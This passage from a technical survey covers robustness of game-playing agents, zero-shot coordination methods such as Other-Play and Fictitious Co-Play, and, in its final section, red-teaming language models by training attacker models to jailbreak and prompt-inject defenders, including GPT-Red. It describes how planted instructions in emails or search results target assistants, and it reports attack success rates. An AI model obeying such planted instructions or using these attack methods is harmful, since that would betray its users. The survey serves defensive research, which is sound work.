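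The delay looks small compared with the training needed to produce it. With 80 opponents, the defence used 81 × 25 million steps, or about 2 billion. The attackers trained for at most 50 million steps, about 2.5% of that total, and were ahead on average by the end.

Attackers that kept training against the self-play agents got worse after about 20 million steps, so by the end of training the self-play agents looked more robust than the population-trained ones. Czempin and Gleave think the attackers' training was unstable. A defender couldn't rely on this decline, since a real attacker could save its best snapshot and use that.

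The results were better in the other game, where one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target and the other has to work it out by watching. The standard attack failed until the researchers let the players send each other one of 50 meaningless messages, which a perfect player would ignore.

In this version, training against two opponents made the agent significantly more robust. Under attack, it scored about as well as a self-play agent did against its normal opponent, as long as the attacker had trained for no more steps than the agent. Training against 4, 8 or 16 opponents worked no better.

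Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows. The landmark game has only a few, while laser tag allows many variations. If that is right, Go could need a very large number of opponents, and each would take far longer to train. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying PSRO or the method behind DeepNash to make Go programs more robust, but they tested neither.

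A partial defence can still be useful if the defender controls access to the agent. Every attacker described here needed millions of steps of play against its victim or the ability to run the victim's network at will. Czempin and Gleave point out that a company offering an agent over the internet could limit how often each user plays it, so even a defence that only doubled the attacker's training time would be useful. The limit would not help against attacks that transfer from a similar public program or that a person can learn from game records.

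## Training cooperative agents that must work with new partners

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees its player the value of the game against any opponent. So if two training runs end at different equilibria, their policies do exactly as well against each other as against their own training opponents.

Team games offer no such guarantee. Suppose two friends have agreed to meet but forgot to say where, and each has to choose the library or the station. The team scores 1 if both choose the same place and 0 otherwise. Meeting at the library and meeting at the station are equally good equilibria, and self-play can end at either. If ten training runs produce six library pairs and four station pairs, every agent scores 1 with its own training partner. But there are 45 ways to pair agents from different runs by choosing two of the ten runs, and the agents choose the same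 place in only 15 + 6 = 21 of them, so the average cross-play score is 21/45, or about 0.47.

If each run ends at the library with probability *p*, the expected cross-play score is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This is 0.5 when *p* is one half and 0.82 when *p* is 0.9. A training method that favours the library gets a better cross-play score, but its agents are no better at adapting. When *p* is 0.9, nine in ten of them would miss a person who went to the station.

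The choice of meeting place is an arbitrary convention. Mistakes also matter more in a team. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a competitive agent expects 3 points but gets 7 because its human opponent plays badly. In the cooperative version, the agent aims for an outcome worth 8 to the team, but the person makes a mistake and the team gets 1.

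In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) coined the term "zero-shot coordination" for the problem of making separately trained agents work together from their first game. They compare it to several companies building self-driving cars. The companies can agree on a training method in advance, but not on the policies it will produce.

### Overcooked with people

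Carroll and colleagues studied the problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, then plate and serve it for 20 points, which go to the team. A game lasts 400 steps. The researchers used five kitchens, including a cramped room where the cooks easily block each other and a ring they can walk around in either direction.

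They compared three kinds of agent in each kitchen:

- **Self-play agents** trained with copies of themselves.
- **Population agents** trained in groups of three. In each pairing, one agent learned while the other stayed fixed, and a modified copy of the best agent regularly replaced the worst.
- **Human-aware agents** trained with a frozen model of a person. To build it, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained a network to imitate the players in half of them.

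In four of the five kitchens, the researchers first trained the human-aware agents with self-play, then phased in the human model as their partner. Without the self-play stage, the agents tended to let the human model do all the work.

The researchers trained a second imitation, the "proxy human", on the other half of the recorded games and used it only for testing. Self-play and population agents scored very well with their training partners but much worse with the proxy human, often no better than an agent that imitated people. The human-aware agents did much better with the proxy. An agent trained directly with the proxy scored far higher than the self-play agents did, so the proxy's own mistakes don't explain their drop. The population agents had the same problem even though their partners were fixed in each round, so freezing partners alone did not solve it.

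The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played with one kind of agent in all five kitchens. The human-aware agents scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the best alternative in the other two. Overall, they did significantly better than self-play agents (p = 0.01) and population agents (p < 0.01). Their advantage was smaller than with the proxy human, perhaps because people learned to work around the agents' habits.

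This result depends partly on which games are counted. The researchers removed 41 games, including broken recordings and games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With the uncooperative games added back, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

Some of the self-play agents' habits were easy to see. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, so they stood waiting for soup there while the person filled the bottom one. In the ring, they walked in only one direction and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way.

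Tests with a model that imitates people are useful for choosing agents, but they can't replace tests with people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compares such models with recorded human play in three of these kitchens and finds that the models miss part of the range of human behaviour.

### Other-Play

A trainer can avoid some conventions without collecting human data. Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, uses the game's symmetries, which are ways of swapping labels that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. In the meeting game, swapping the names "library" and "station" is a symmetry. Training works as follows:

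1. List the game's symmetries.
2. At the start of each game, draw a random relabelling for each agent.
3. Let each agent observe and act under its own labels.
4. Update the policy as in ordinary self-play.

If Φ is the set of symmetries, π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy, and *J* is the team's average score, the aim is to find

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

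An agent that always goes to the library now finds its partner at the station half the time. In the basic meeting game, this doesn't help, because no policy can average more than 0.5. But suppose there is also a café, slightly out of the way for both friends, where meeting scores 0.8:

| Policy | Score in self-play | Score under Other-Play |
|---|---|---|
| Always library | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always station | 1 | 0.5 |
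| Library or station at random | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always café | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Agents trained by ordinary self-play avoid the café because it scores less than 1, whereas Other-Play agents choose it because it is the only place that relabelling leaves unchanged. Hu and colleagues tested a version with ten levers. If both agents pulled the same lever, they scored 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Over 30 seeds, the self-play agents scored 1 in training but failed with partners from other runs, while the Other-Play agents scored 0.9 both in training and with partners from other runs.

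*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) makes the payoff table of a tiny card game symmetric so that the game tests coordination.

The larger test was Hanabi, a game in which players work together to build stacks of cards in five colours, for at most 25 points. Each player sees the other players' cards but not their own, and must rely on a limited number of hints about colour or rank. The colours can be relabelled in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways without changing the game.

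The researchers trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs and three seeds per design:

| Training method | Average with training partner | Average with other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction is an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is safe to play or discard. On its own, it raised cross-play scores more than Other-Play did. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards instead of on a private code.

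For example, one self-play agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but an agent from another run read it as "play your second card". Other-Play prevents codes that give each colour a different meaning, but not codes that treat all colours alike. The worst partner among agents trained with Other-Play alone used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

Twenty people from a board-game club, familiar with Hanabi but not experts, then played one game with the best agent trained with both methods and one with an earlier self-play agent. With the first agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45% of games. With the second, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85%. The researchers used each deck once with each agent, with a different person each time. The first agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. With so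 few games and only one agent of each kind, the study can't show how much of the improvement came from Other-Play.

The method also needs someone to supply the symmetries. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, point out that finding them automatically is computationally hard. They instead use a hierarchy in which each level learns to respond to the level below, and report competitive cross-play when all levels train at the same time. Hu and colleagues had tried a similar hierarchy in Hanabi without success, so how the levels are trained may matter.

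Two Other-Play agents can be incompatible even when they are trained with the right symmetries. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives an example in which two players choose levers twice and see each other's first choice. If they match in the first round, both can repeat their choice or both can switch. Relabelling the levers doesn't affect either plan, and each works perfectly when both players follow it, but an agent that repeats won't match a partner that switches.

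### Fictitious Co-Play

Another approach is to let the agent practise with many conventions, so that it learns to follow whichever one its partner uses. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, call their version Fictitious Co-Play. It works in two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, changing only the random seed. Save three snapshots of each: one before training, one when it reaches about half its final reward, and one at the end.
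2. Freeze all 96 snapshots. Train a new agent with a partner drawn at random from this pool for each game.

Different seeds produce partners with different conventions, and different snapshots provide different levels of skill. The partners are frozen so that the new agent has to do all the adapting. If a partner kept learning, it could adapt to the new agent, and the two might settle on a single convention.

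In the meeting game, this works only if the agent can see some of its partner's behaviour before it commits. If it sees its partner walking towards the station, it can learn to follow. If it has to choose blindly and half the pool goes to each place, it scores 0.5 whatever it does.

Strouse and colleagues tested the agents in the same five kitchen layouts, with tomatoes instead of onions. The table shows average deliveries per game with partners the agents hadn't trained with:

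| Training partners, from 32 runs | Imitated human | Held-out agents of mixed skill | Untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three snapshots per run | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Final snapshot only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Final snapshot only, varied network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Three snapshots per run, varied network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

Leaving out the earlier snapshots cut deliveries with the imitated human by more than half. Adding more runs had a smaller effect. With three snapshots per run, deliveries rose from 8.4 with four runs to 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128. So the 12 partners of mixed skill from four runs were much more useful than 32 experts. The last column is a weaker test of generalisation, since the pool already contained untrained agents from other seeds.

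In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with self-play, population or human-aware agents (p < 0.001 for each). People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each alternative, though only narrowly to the human-aware agent (p = 0.047).

Weak training partners may have helped because people often stood still, which a fully trained self-play partner rarely does. People also used both pots about equally, as the Fictitious Co-Play agent did, while the other agents strongly preferred one.

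These results don't show that human data is unnecessary. The human-aware agents learned from only half of the five games recorded per kitchen, and a better human model might have changed the ranking. Building the frozen pool also takes a lot of compute, since each of the 32 partners trained for a billion steps before the final agent started. Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool.

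Different seeds don't always produce different conventions, so later researchers have tried to create variety deliberately. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains new partners to coordinate badly with earlier ones. Its user study in Overcooked found that people follow several conventions, which supports training agents with more than one.

Frozen snapshots are still in use. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) builds a pool of 16 partners with different styles and skill levels, then tests its agents with a separate pool built in the same way, so the agents face new partners but not new kinds of partner.

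### Varied environments

Carroll and colleagues had suggested training one agent on many kitchens, which might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tried this, using ordinary self-play and no frozen partners. Their method, cross-environment cooperation (CEC), has three steps:

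1. Take the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, and place the pots, ingredients, plates and serving points at random. Check that the cooks can still make soup.
2. Sometimes rotate the kitchen by 90 degrees.
3. Let the agent play with a copy of itself in this kitchen, then generate another.

The generator can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. An agent that has memorised "walk to the third square from the left" will fail in most of them, so it has to work out where the pots are and what its partner is doing. Its network needs memory to do this, and agents without memory failed to learn.

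In a simpler game, two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and have to reach two different goal squares. CEC agents from different runs scored 0.931 together on a layout they had never trained on, where perfect play scores 0.955. Adding a second pair of goals created more ways to succeed, and so more conventions to choose from, and CEC agents coordinated much less reliably. They scored 0.404, compared with 0.251 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.083 for self-play, both of which had trained on that layout.

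In Overcooked, CEC agents trained for 3 billion steps with the five standard kitchens held out. In those kitchens, they still did better with new partners than agents trained there by self-play, Fictitious Co-Play or E3T, a form of self-play that adds randomness to the partner's actions and uses a network to predict them. In 100 newly generated kitchens, the agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero. This test favours CEC, because the new kitchens came from the same generator as its training kitchens and reused the same sets of walls.

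After another 100 million training steps in one standard kitchen, CEC agents scored better with new partners in that kitchen but worse in the 100 new kitchens.

Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people, 40 for each of two standard kitchens. CEC agents scored significantly higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play agents did, but lower than E3T agents, which had trained in those kitchens. People nevertheless rated CEC agents as less frustrating and better at adapting than E3T agents. CEC agents also collided with people least often. The researchers think the agents may have lowered the team's score by getting out of people's way, especially when the person was playing badly.

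### Partners, environments or both

Jha and colleagues' results suggest that varied environments can help agents more than varied partners, but agents trained with both did poorly. The researchers trained E3T agents across many kitchens, with half of the partner's behaviour made random. With new partners in the standard kitchens, these agents averaged 28.21 points, compared with 130.51 for CEC alone. They also learned more slowly, reaching about half of CEC's reward in the same training time. The researchers suspect that the combination needs larger networks and longer training. Random actions are also a crude substitute for partners with real conventions.

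Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, instead combined CEC with Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained a group of agents separately in self-play, each across many kitchens, and saved early, middle and late snapshots. They then froze these snapshots and trained a new agent with them, drawing a partner and a kitchen for each game. The new agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, which required it to anticipate its partner because the next state depends on what both cooks do.

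In their simplest task, which is close to the meeting game, two agents on a grid earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. CEC agents coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When both the positions and the partner were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with the combined method. Varying the environment therefore didn't stop self-play from producing incompatible conventions.

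Overcooked showed signs of the same problem. In one situation, a cook holding an onion stood just below a pot. Some CEC agents tended to move left and others to go for the pot, even though all had trained across the same range of kitchens.

In a study with 73 people in two standard kitchens, the combined method scored significantly higher than CEC, Fictitious Co-Play and three other methods that vary the partners. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. The study did not include E3T, which had scored highest with people in Jha's study, so it doesn't show whether the combined method is better than E3T.

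The results favour varying both partners and environments, at least in Overcooked and the goal game. They don't show how much of the advantage over CEC came from the frozen partners, because the combined method also added the prediction task, and removing that task clearly reduced cross-play performance. Someone training an agent for only one fixed kitchen may not need varied environments.

These human studies of cooking all used the same small set of kitchens, where each cook can see everything. *OvercookedV2* argues that the original game is inadequate for comparing methods of zero-shot coordination, and introduces a version that requires more coordination. Success in the original kitchens is weak evidence that a method will work when partners have different information.

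### Rotating partners that keep learning

Partner variety doesn't always seem necessary. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (LeRoy and Kolb, 2025) compares Rotating Policy Training with ordinary independent learners trained using PPO, on a task in which two drones chase targets while two observers help the drones see them.

The rotating method keeps three policies for each agent, each using a different learning algorithm. It draws one for every agent at the start of a game. No policy is permanently frozen, and all of them learn over the run. The researchers then tested the PPO policies, replacing one team member in each game with a policy trained by a fourth algorithm:

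| Training method | Average with training teammates | Average with a new teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 125.06 | 129.38 |
| Rotating policies | 153.38 | 174.52 |

The independent learners did as well with the new teammate as with their own, so there was no sign of overfitting. LeRoy and Kolb suggest that learning partners change enough during training to prevent fixed conventions. This doesn't always hold, since independent learners have overfitted to one another in laser tag and Overcooked. This task may have fewer conventions to disagree about. The test was also mild, with only one new kind of teammate and the rest of the team unchanged.

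The scores also don't show that the two methods are equally good. The rotating method scored 35% more with the new teammate, but LeRoy and Kolb call the difference statistically insignificant because the standard deviations, 153.70 and 180.29, are large and overlap. Those figures measure how much scores varied between games, not how uncertain the averages are. With about 106 independent games per method, a gap of this size would be significant at the usual 5% level. A proper comparison would also need several training runs of each method. However, rotation used three times as many training steps in total, so it would have to produce a real improvement to be worthwhile.

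### Is cross-play between seeds enough?

Most of these comparisons pair agents that share the same code and differ only in their random seeds. Zero-shot coordination is meant to work between agents built by different teams, who may write the code differently. Testing only across seeds could therefore make a method look more reliable than it is.

*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* tests this for Other-Play in Yokai, a recent alternative to Hanabi. The researchers wrote 22 versions of the training program, changing details such as the type of memory network, the learning-rate schedule and the initial parameters. They trained eight seeds of each, for 176 policies in total, and discarded 11 versions whose agents played poorly even with their own training partners. For the rest, they compared two averages:

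| Pairing | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds, same version | 4.89 | 4.61–5.17 |
| Different versions | 4.85 | 4.75–4.94 |

Changing the version made almost no difference, which supports using the test that takes fewer resources. But the experiment covered only one game, one coordination method and one underlying learning algorithm. A single team also wrote all the versions, so the experiment doesn't capture the misunderstandings that can arise when other teams work from a published description. Discarding half the versions was reasonable for measuring compatibility, but a team that happened to choose a discarded version would have ended up with a poor agent.

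In Hu and colleagues' Hanabi experiments, agents trained with Other-Play coordinated almost perfectly when they had the simplest network design, but larger designs led to different strategies and lower cross-play scores.

Cross-play between seeds is a poor guide to how well an agent will work with people. The self-play agent in the Hanabi study averaged 20.99 points with agents from other seeds, but only 9.15 with people. Jha and colleagues also paired agents trained by different methods, to catch habits that every seed shares. These pairings still miss human behaviour that none of the methods produces, so an agent meant to work with people needs to be tested with them.

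## Freezing attackers and defenders when training language models

Some people try to make language models misbehave. In a jailbreak, a user words a harmful request so that the model answers when it should refuse. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file, hoping an AI assistant will read and follow them. Developers look for these failures by attacking their own models, a practice called red teaming, and some now train a second language model to write the attacks.

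Safety training can be set up as a game between two policies, an attacker and a defender. The attacker writes a message, the defender responds, and a judge, usually another language model, scores the response. The attacker earns reward when the response is harmful, and the defender when it is safe.

Refusing everything is an easy best response for a defender that trains only on attacks, so trainers mix in harmless requests. Suppose half the requests are attacks, and the defender scores 1 for refusing an attack or helping with a harmless request, and 0 otherwise. Refusing everything then averages 0.5, while a defender that can tell the two apart averages 1.

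### Four ways to arrange the training

The trainer has to decide which side learns:

| Who learns | What stays fixed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Defender only | the attacker, or a stored set of attacks | the defender learns to resist only those attacks |
| Attacker only | the defender | the attacker repeats whatever works on that defender |
| Each side in turn | the other side, until the roles swap | one side gets too far ahead |
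| Both together | nothing | each side still meets only one opponent |

A stored set of attacks is the simplest kind of frozen opponent. Unlike a frozen attacker model, it can't respond to what the defender does.

Training only the attacker helps find weaknesses and can also prepare the attacker for later rounds. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attackers this way at Microsoft, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the frozen defender. Their strongest attacker, which could adapt its messages over several turns, succeeded on 90% of the harmful goals in one test set. On the same goals, it had success rates of 88–93% against three models it had not trained against. An attacker trained against one frozen defender can therefore work on others too, although these three models were much smaller than GPT-4.1 and may have been easier to attack.

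The attacker needs this training. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested a model of the same size that had lost its safety training but had never practised attacking. Limited to a single message, it succeeded 22.5% of the time on those goals, compared with 79.1% for a trained attacker under the same limit.

### Taking turns

Bullwinkel and colleagues then trained attackers and defenders in alternation. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

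$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Suppose an attacker writes eight attacks for one goal, and two succeed with a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the two successful attacks more likely and the others less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that goal. A defender that resists all eight equally well learns nothing from them either, which is why a weak attacker makes a poor training opponent.

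The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the attacker alone against a frozen defender, so that it starts with some skill.
2. Freeze the defender and update the attacker for 10 steps. The judge rewards attacks that draw out a harmful answer, and gives a smaller reward for sticking to the assigned goal.
3. Freeze the attacker and update the defender for 10 steps. Half the goals in each batch are harmful and go through the attacker. The other half are harmless requests, which the defender receives directly and earns reward for answering in relevant detail.
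4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to 500 steps.

The researchers kept the version of the defender from when the attacker's success levelled off. They say that training it past that point risks fitting it to the attacker's narrow range of strategies.

They trained a defender with 7 billion parameters against attackers with 7 and 14 billion. The first three columns of the table give the percentage of attacks from public test sets that succeeded. The next two give the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the defender answered. MMLU is an exam of general knowledge. AdvGame is an earlier method that also trains both attacker and defender, but it learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

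| Defender | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | WildJailbreak harmless | XSTest harmless | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 99.2 | 95.6 | 73.5 |
| Trained with 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 73.4 |
| Trained with 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 88.8 | 93.6 | 73.3 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 94.4 | 81.2 | 71.8 |

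The alternating method made the defender much safer and barely changed its general knowledge. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a stronger attacker produces a more robust defender. However, the defender trained with the larger attacker also refused more harmless WildJailbreak requests, so part of its advantage may come from refusing more often. Each of the two defenders comes from a single training run.

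A separate experiment with three seeds per version tested parts of the recipe. The figures are average attack success rates, with the standard deviation between seeds:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, 10-step turns | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 |
| 1-step turns | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 |
| Attacker starts untrained | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 |

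The length of the freeze made little measurable difference. The largest gap between 10-step and 1-step turns, on DAN, is about one standard error. Starting with an untrained attacker looks more harmful, and the researchers report that the defender then dominates because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. But the 10-point gap on WildJailbreak is also only about one standard error, because the results varied so much between seeds.

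### One model playing both sides

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method that trains a single model as both attacker and defender, with no frozen opponent. Each role has its own instructions and can reason privately before it writes. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. It wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. After every batch of games, one update changes the shared parameters using the results of both roles.

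Liu and colleagues support the design with a theorem that every answer is safe, at least in the judge's view, at a Nash equilibrium of an idealised version of this game. An unsafe answer scores −1 for the defender, a plain refusal scores 0 and a helpful safe answer can score more. Suppose one message draws an unsafe answer at equilibrium. The attacker could send that message every time, so an attacker playing a best response must hold the defender's score to −1. But the defender could then raise its score to 0 by refusing everything, so it was not playing a best response, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

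The researchers argue that fixing either side breaks the process needed to reach this equilibrium. The objection applies to freezing one side for the whole run, but not to staged training in general. Fictitious play and double oracle use fixed opponents at each stage and can still approach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, while self-play between the latest policies can cycle. The theorem describes the equilibrium but doesn't show that Self-RedTeam reaches it.

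The experiments compare self-play with training only the defender on a fixed set of requests. These are the results for a model with 14 billion parameters. The first four columns again give the percentage of attacks that succeeded. AlpacaEval measures general helpfulness as the percentage of times a judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4o's. "Imitation" means the model also trained on ordinary answers written by its original version.

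| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 74.2 | 21.7 | 13.1 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Defender only | 9.4 | 51.4 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 5.4 | 27.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Defender only, with imitation | 12.2 | 50.5 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, with imitation | 8.0 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

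Without imitation, self-play cut attack success well below the defender-only level on all four tests, but both methods lowered the model's AlpacaEval score by over a third. Adding imitation restored that score but lost some of the safety gains. Self-play still had lower attack success than defender-only training on three of the four tests, with no difference on DAN. Imitation did not fully protect every model's general ability. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained by self-play with imitation fell from 24.7 to 21.4 on AlpacaEval.

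The defender-only model had reached near-perfect scores on its own training requests, which Liu and colleagues interpret as overfitting to static attacks. But the comparison with self-play doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. According to their description, the defender-only model trained on plain requests, while the self-play model trained on a mixture of plain and rewritten ones. Training against a frozen attacker that rewrote the same requests might have closed part of the gap. Self-play also generated 50% more training examples.

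Self-play training used a game that lasted only one turn, and it gave the 14-billion-parameter model limited protection against a new automated attacker that plans over several turns. That attacker succeeded 66% of the time after training, down from 76% before.

The attacker trained alone against a frozen defender showed the clearest specialisation, using the same broad tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. The self-play attacker used no single tactic in more than 30%. Because the frozen defender never adapted, the first attacker could keep succeeding with the same approach.

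These results are hard to compare directly with Bullwinkel's. Liu and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter defender answered 96.0% of harmless XSTest requests, but Bullwinkel and colleagues list Self-RedTeam at 82.8%, a figure they took from the AdvGame paper. Differences in training or testing between papers can evidently change results by as much as the effects under study.

### GPT-Red

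In July 2026, OpenAI described a much larger project in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). The company trained an attacker that specialises in prompt injection, using about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model. The attacker, GPT-Red, started from GPT-5.5 and trained against a varied group of defenders that were learning at the same time.

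In each training game, the attacker could change one piece of outside content, such as a search result or an email, that the defender would read while doing a task. The attacker could test several drafts on the defender before submitting one. It earned no reward if automatic checks found that its attack broke the rules of the exercise. The defender earned reward for ignoring the planted instructions and finishing its original task.

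Before the full run, the researchers compared three kinds of attacker in a smaller experiment. Two were frozen language models instructed but not trained to attack, one of which could test and revise its drafts. The third was trained alongside the defender. On held-out tests, defenders trained against the third kind improved fastest and ended up most robust.

The paper shows this result only as a graph. The result is good evidence for training the attacker but weaker evidence against freezing it, because neither frozen attacker had been trained to attack. To measure the effect of freezing, the researchers would have needed to train an attacker, freeze it, and compare it with one that kept learning.

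Wallace and colleagues also played attackers and defenders from different points in the run against each other. Later attackers did better against nearly every saved defender, old or new. This suggests the attacker was adding skills instead of cycling or forgetting, though all the defenders in this test came from the same run.

Two other findings concern the range of opponents:

- **Attacker-only training.** Attackers that trained while the defender stayed fixed did well mainly against that defender and worse against others. They were also more likely to settle on a few strategies. The researchers report this without publishing the results.
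- **A single defender.** In preliminary runs where both sides learned but there was only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The paper gives no figures for this either.

The second finding is another case of overfitting without freezing. A further experiment shows freezing without overfitting. An early version of GPT-Red trained against nine frozen defenders, and many attacks that succeeded against one defender failed when replayed on the other eight. The attacker had learned to probe each model and tailor its attack, so a varied group of frozen defenders was enough to produce varied attacks. The experiment doesn't show whether freezing the defenders works better than letting them keep learning, because it had no matching run with nine learning defenders.

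OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write training attacks for GPT-5.6, its next production model. This step resembles training only the defender, against a skilled attacker. In a held-out exercise, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6. On attacks and tasks kept out of the model's training, its resistance rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%. It resisted 95.9% of one class of attack, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, an older model that had not trained on attacks from a strong automated attacker. The two models differ in other ways, so GPT-Red may not account for the whole improvement.

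All of this evidence comes from the developer of both the attacker and the defenders, and outsiders would find it hard to repeat the work at this scale. GPT-Red's low success rate against GPT-5.6 is also weak evidence of how GPT-5.6 would fare against a future attacker. In Go, repaired programs still lost to newly trained attackers, and a new attacker would be a harder test here too.

### Why attackers repeat themselves

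A repetitive attacker is a problem because the defender then practises against only a few kinds of attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw their attackers settle on a narrow set of approaches and tried to prevent this with an entropy bonus, the reward for unpredictability that helps in Stratego. The bonus made the attacks slightly more varied, mostly in wording rather than underlying strategy, but cut their success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. A stronger bonus made the text incoherent.

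Two follow-up studies measured how quickly the variety disappears. For *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava alternated between training an attacker and a defender, updating the attacker twice before each defender update. After every attacker update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 test goals. Another model converted each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so similar attacks got similar lists. Tava divided the average distance between attacks on the same goal by the untrained attacker's average. A score of 0.5 means the attacks are half as far apart, on average, as before training.

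In three runs with different seeds, the score after 24 attacker updates was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. In two of the runs, the attacks first became more varied, with scores peaking at 1.41 and 1.66 before falling. Longer attacks tend to score lower on this measure, and the attacks grew longer during training. Comparing attacks of similar length gave final scores of about 0.7.

This first study had no frozen-defender run, so it couldn't show whether training the defender helped. It was also evaluated on the goals Tava used to track progress during training, and the reserved test goals went unused. Tava decided to stop after seeing the scores fall below the study's threshold of 0.75, partly because of the budget. Deciding to stop after seeing the scores makes the reported confidence intervals somewhat optimistic.

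The second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), added the missing comparison. It used one seed, with one run for each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Diversity after 12 attacker updates | After 24 | First update below 0.75 | Attacks succeeding after 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender also trained | 0.891 | 0.552 | 16 | 84% |
| Defender frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 | 10 | 67% |
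| Defender also trained, attacker's learning rate halved | 0.995 | 0.705 | 19 | 53% |

Compared with freezing the defender, training it delayed the attacker's loss of variety but didn't prevent it, and by the end attacks in the first two runs were about equally limited in variety. The attackers' success rates at update 12 differed, which could have affected the comparison. At points in training where 50–60% of attacks succeeded, average diversity was 0.87 with a learning defender and 0.64 with a frozen one, though each average comes from only a few measurements.

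Tava traces the narrowing to the attacker's reward, which depended only on success. From the first update, successful attacks resembled each other more than attacks in general did. New attacks that resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled an earlier failure, whether or not the defender was learning. Each update could therefore make the attacks more alike. By the end of the run with a learning defender, over 80% of the attacks began with the same four words. The explanation fits the records, but Tava did not test it by changing the reward.

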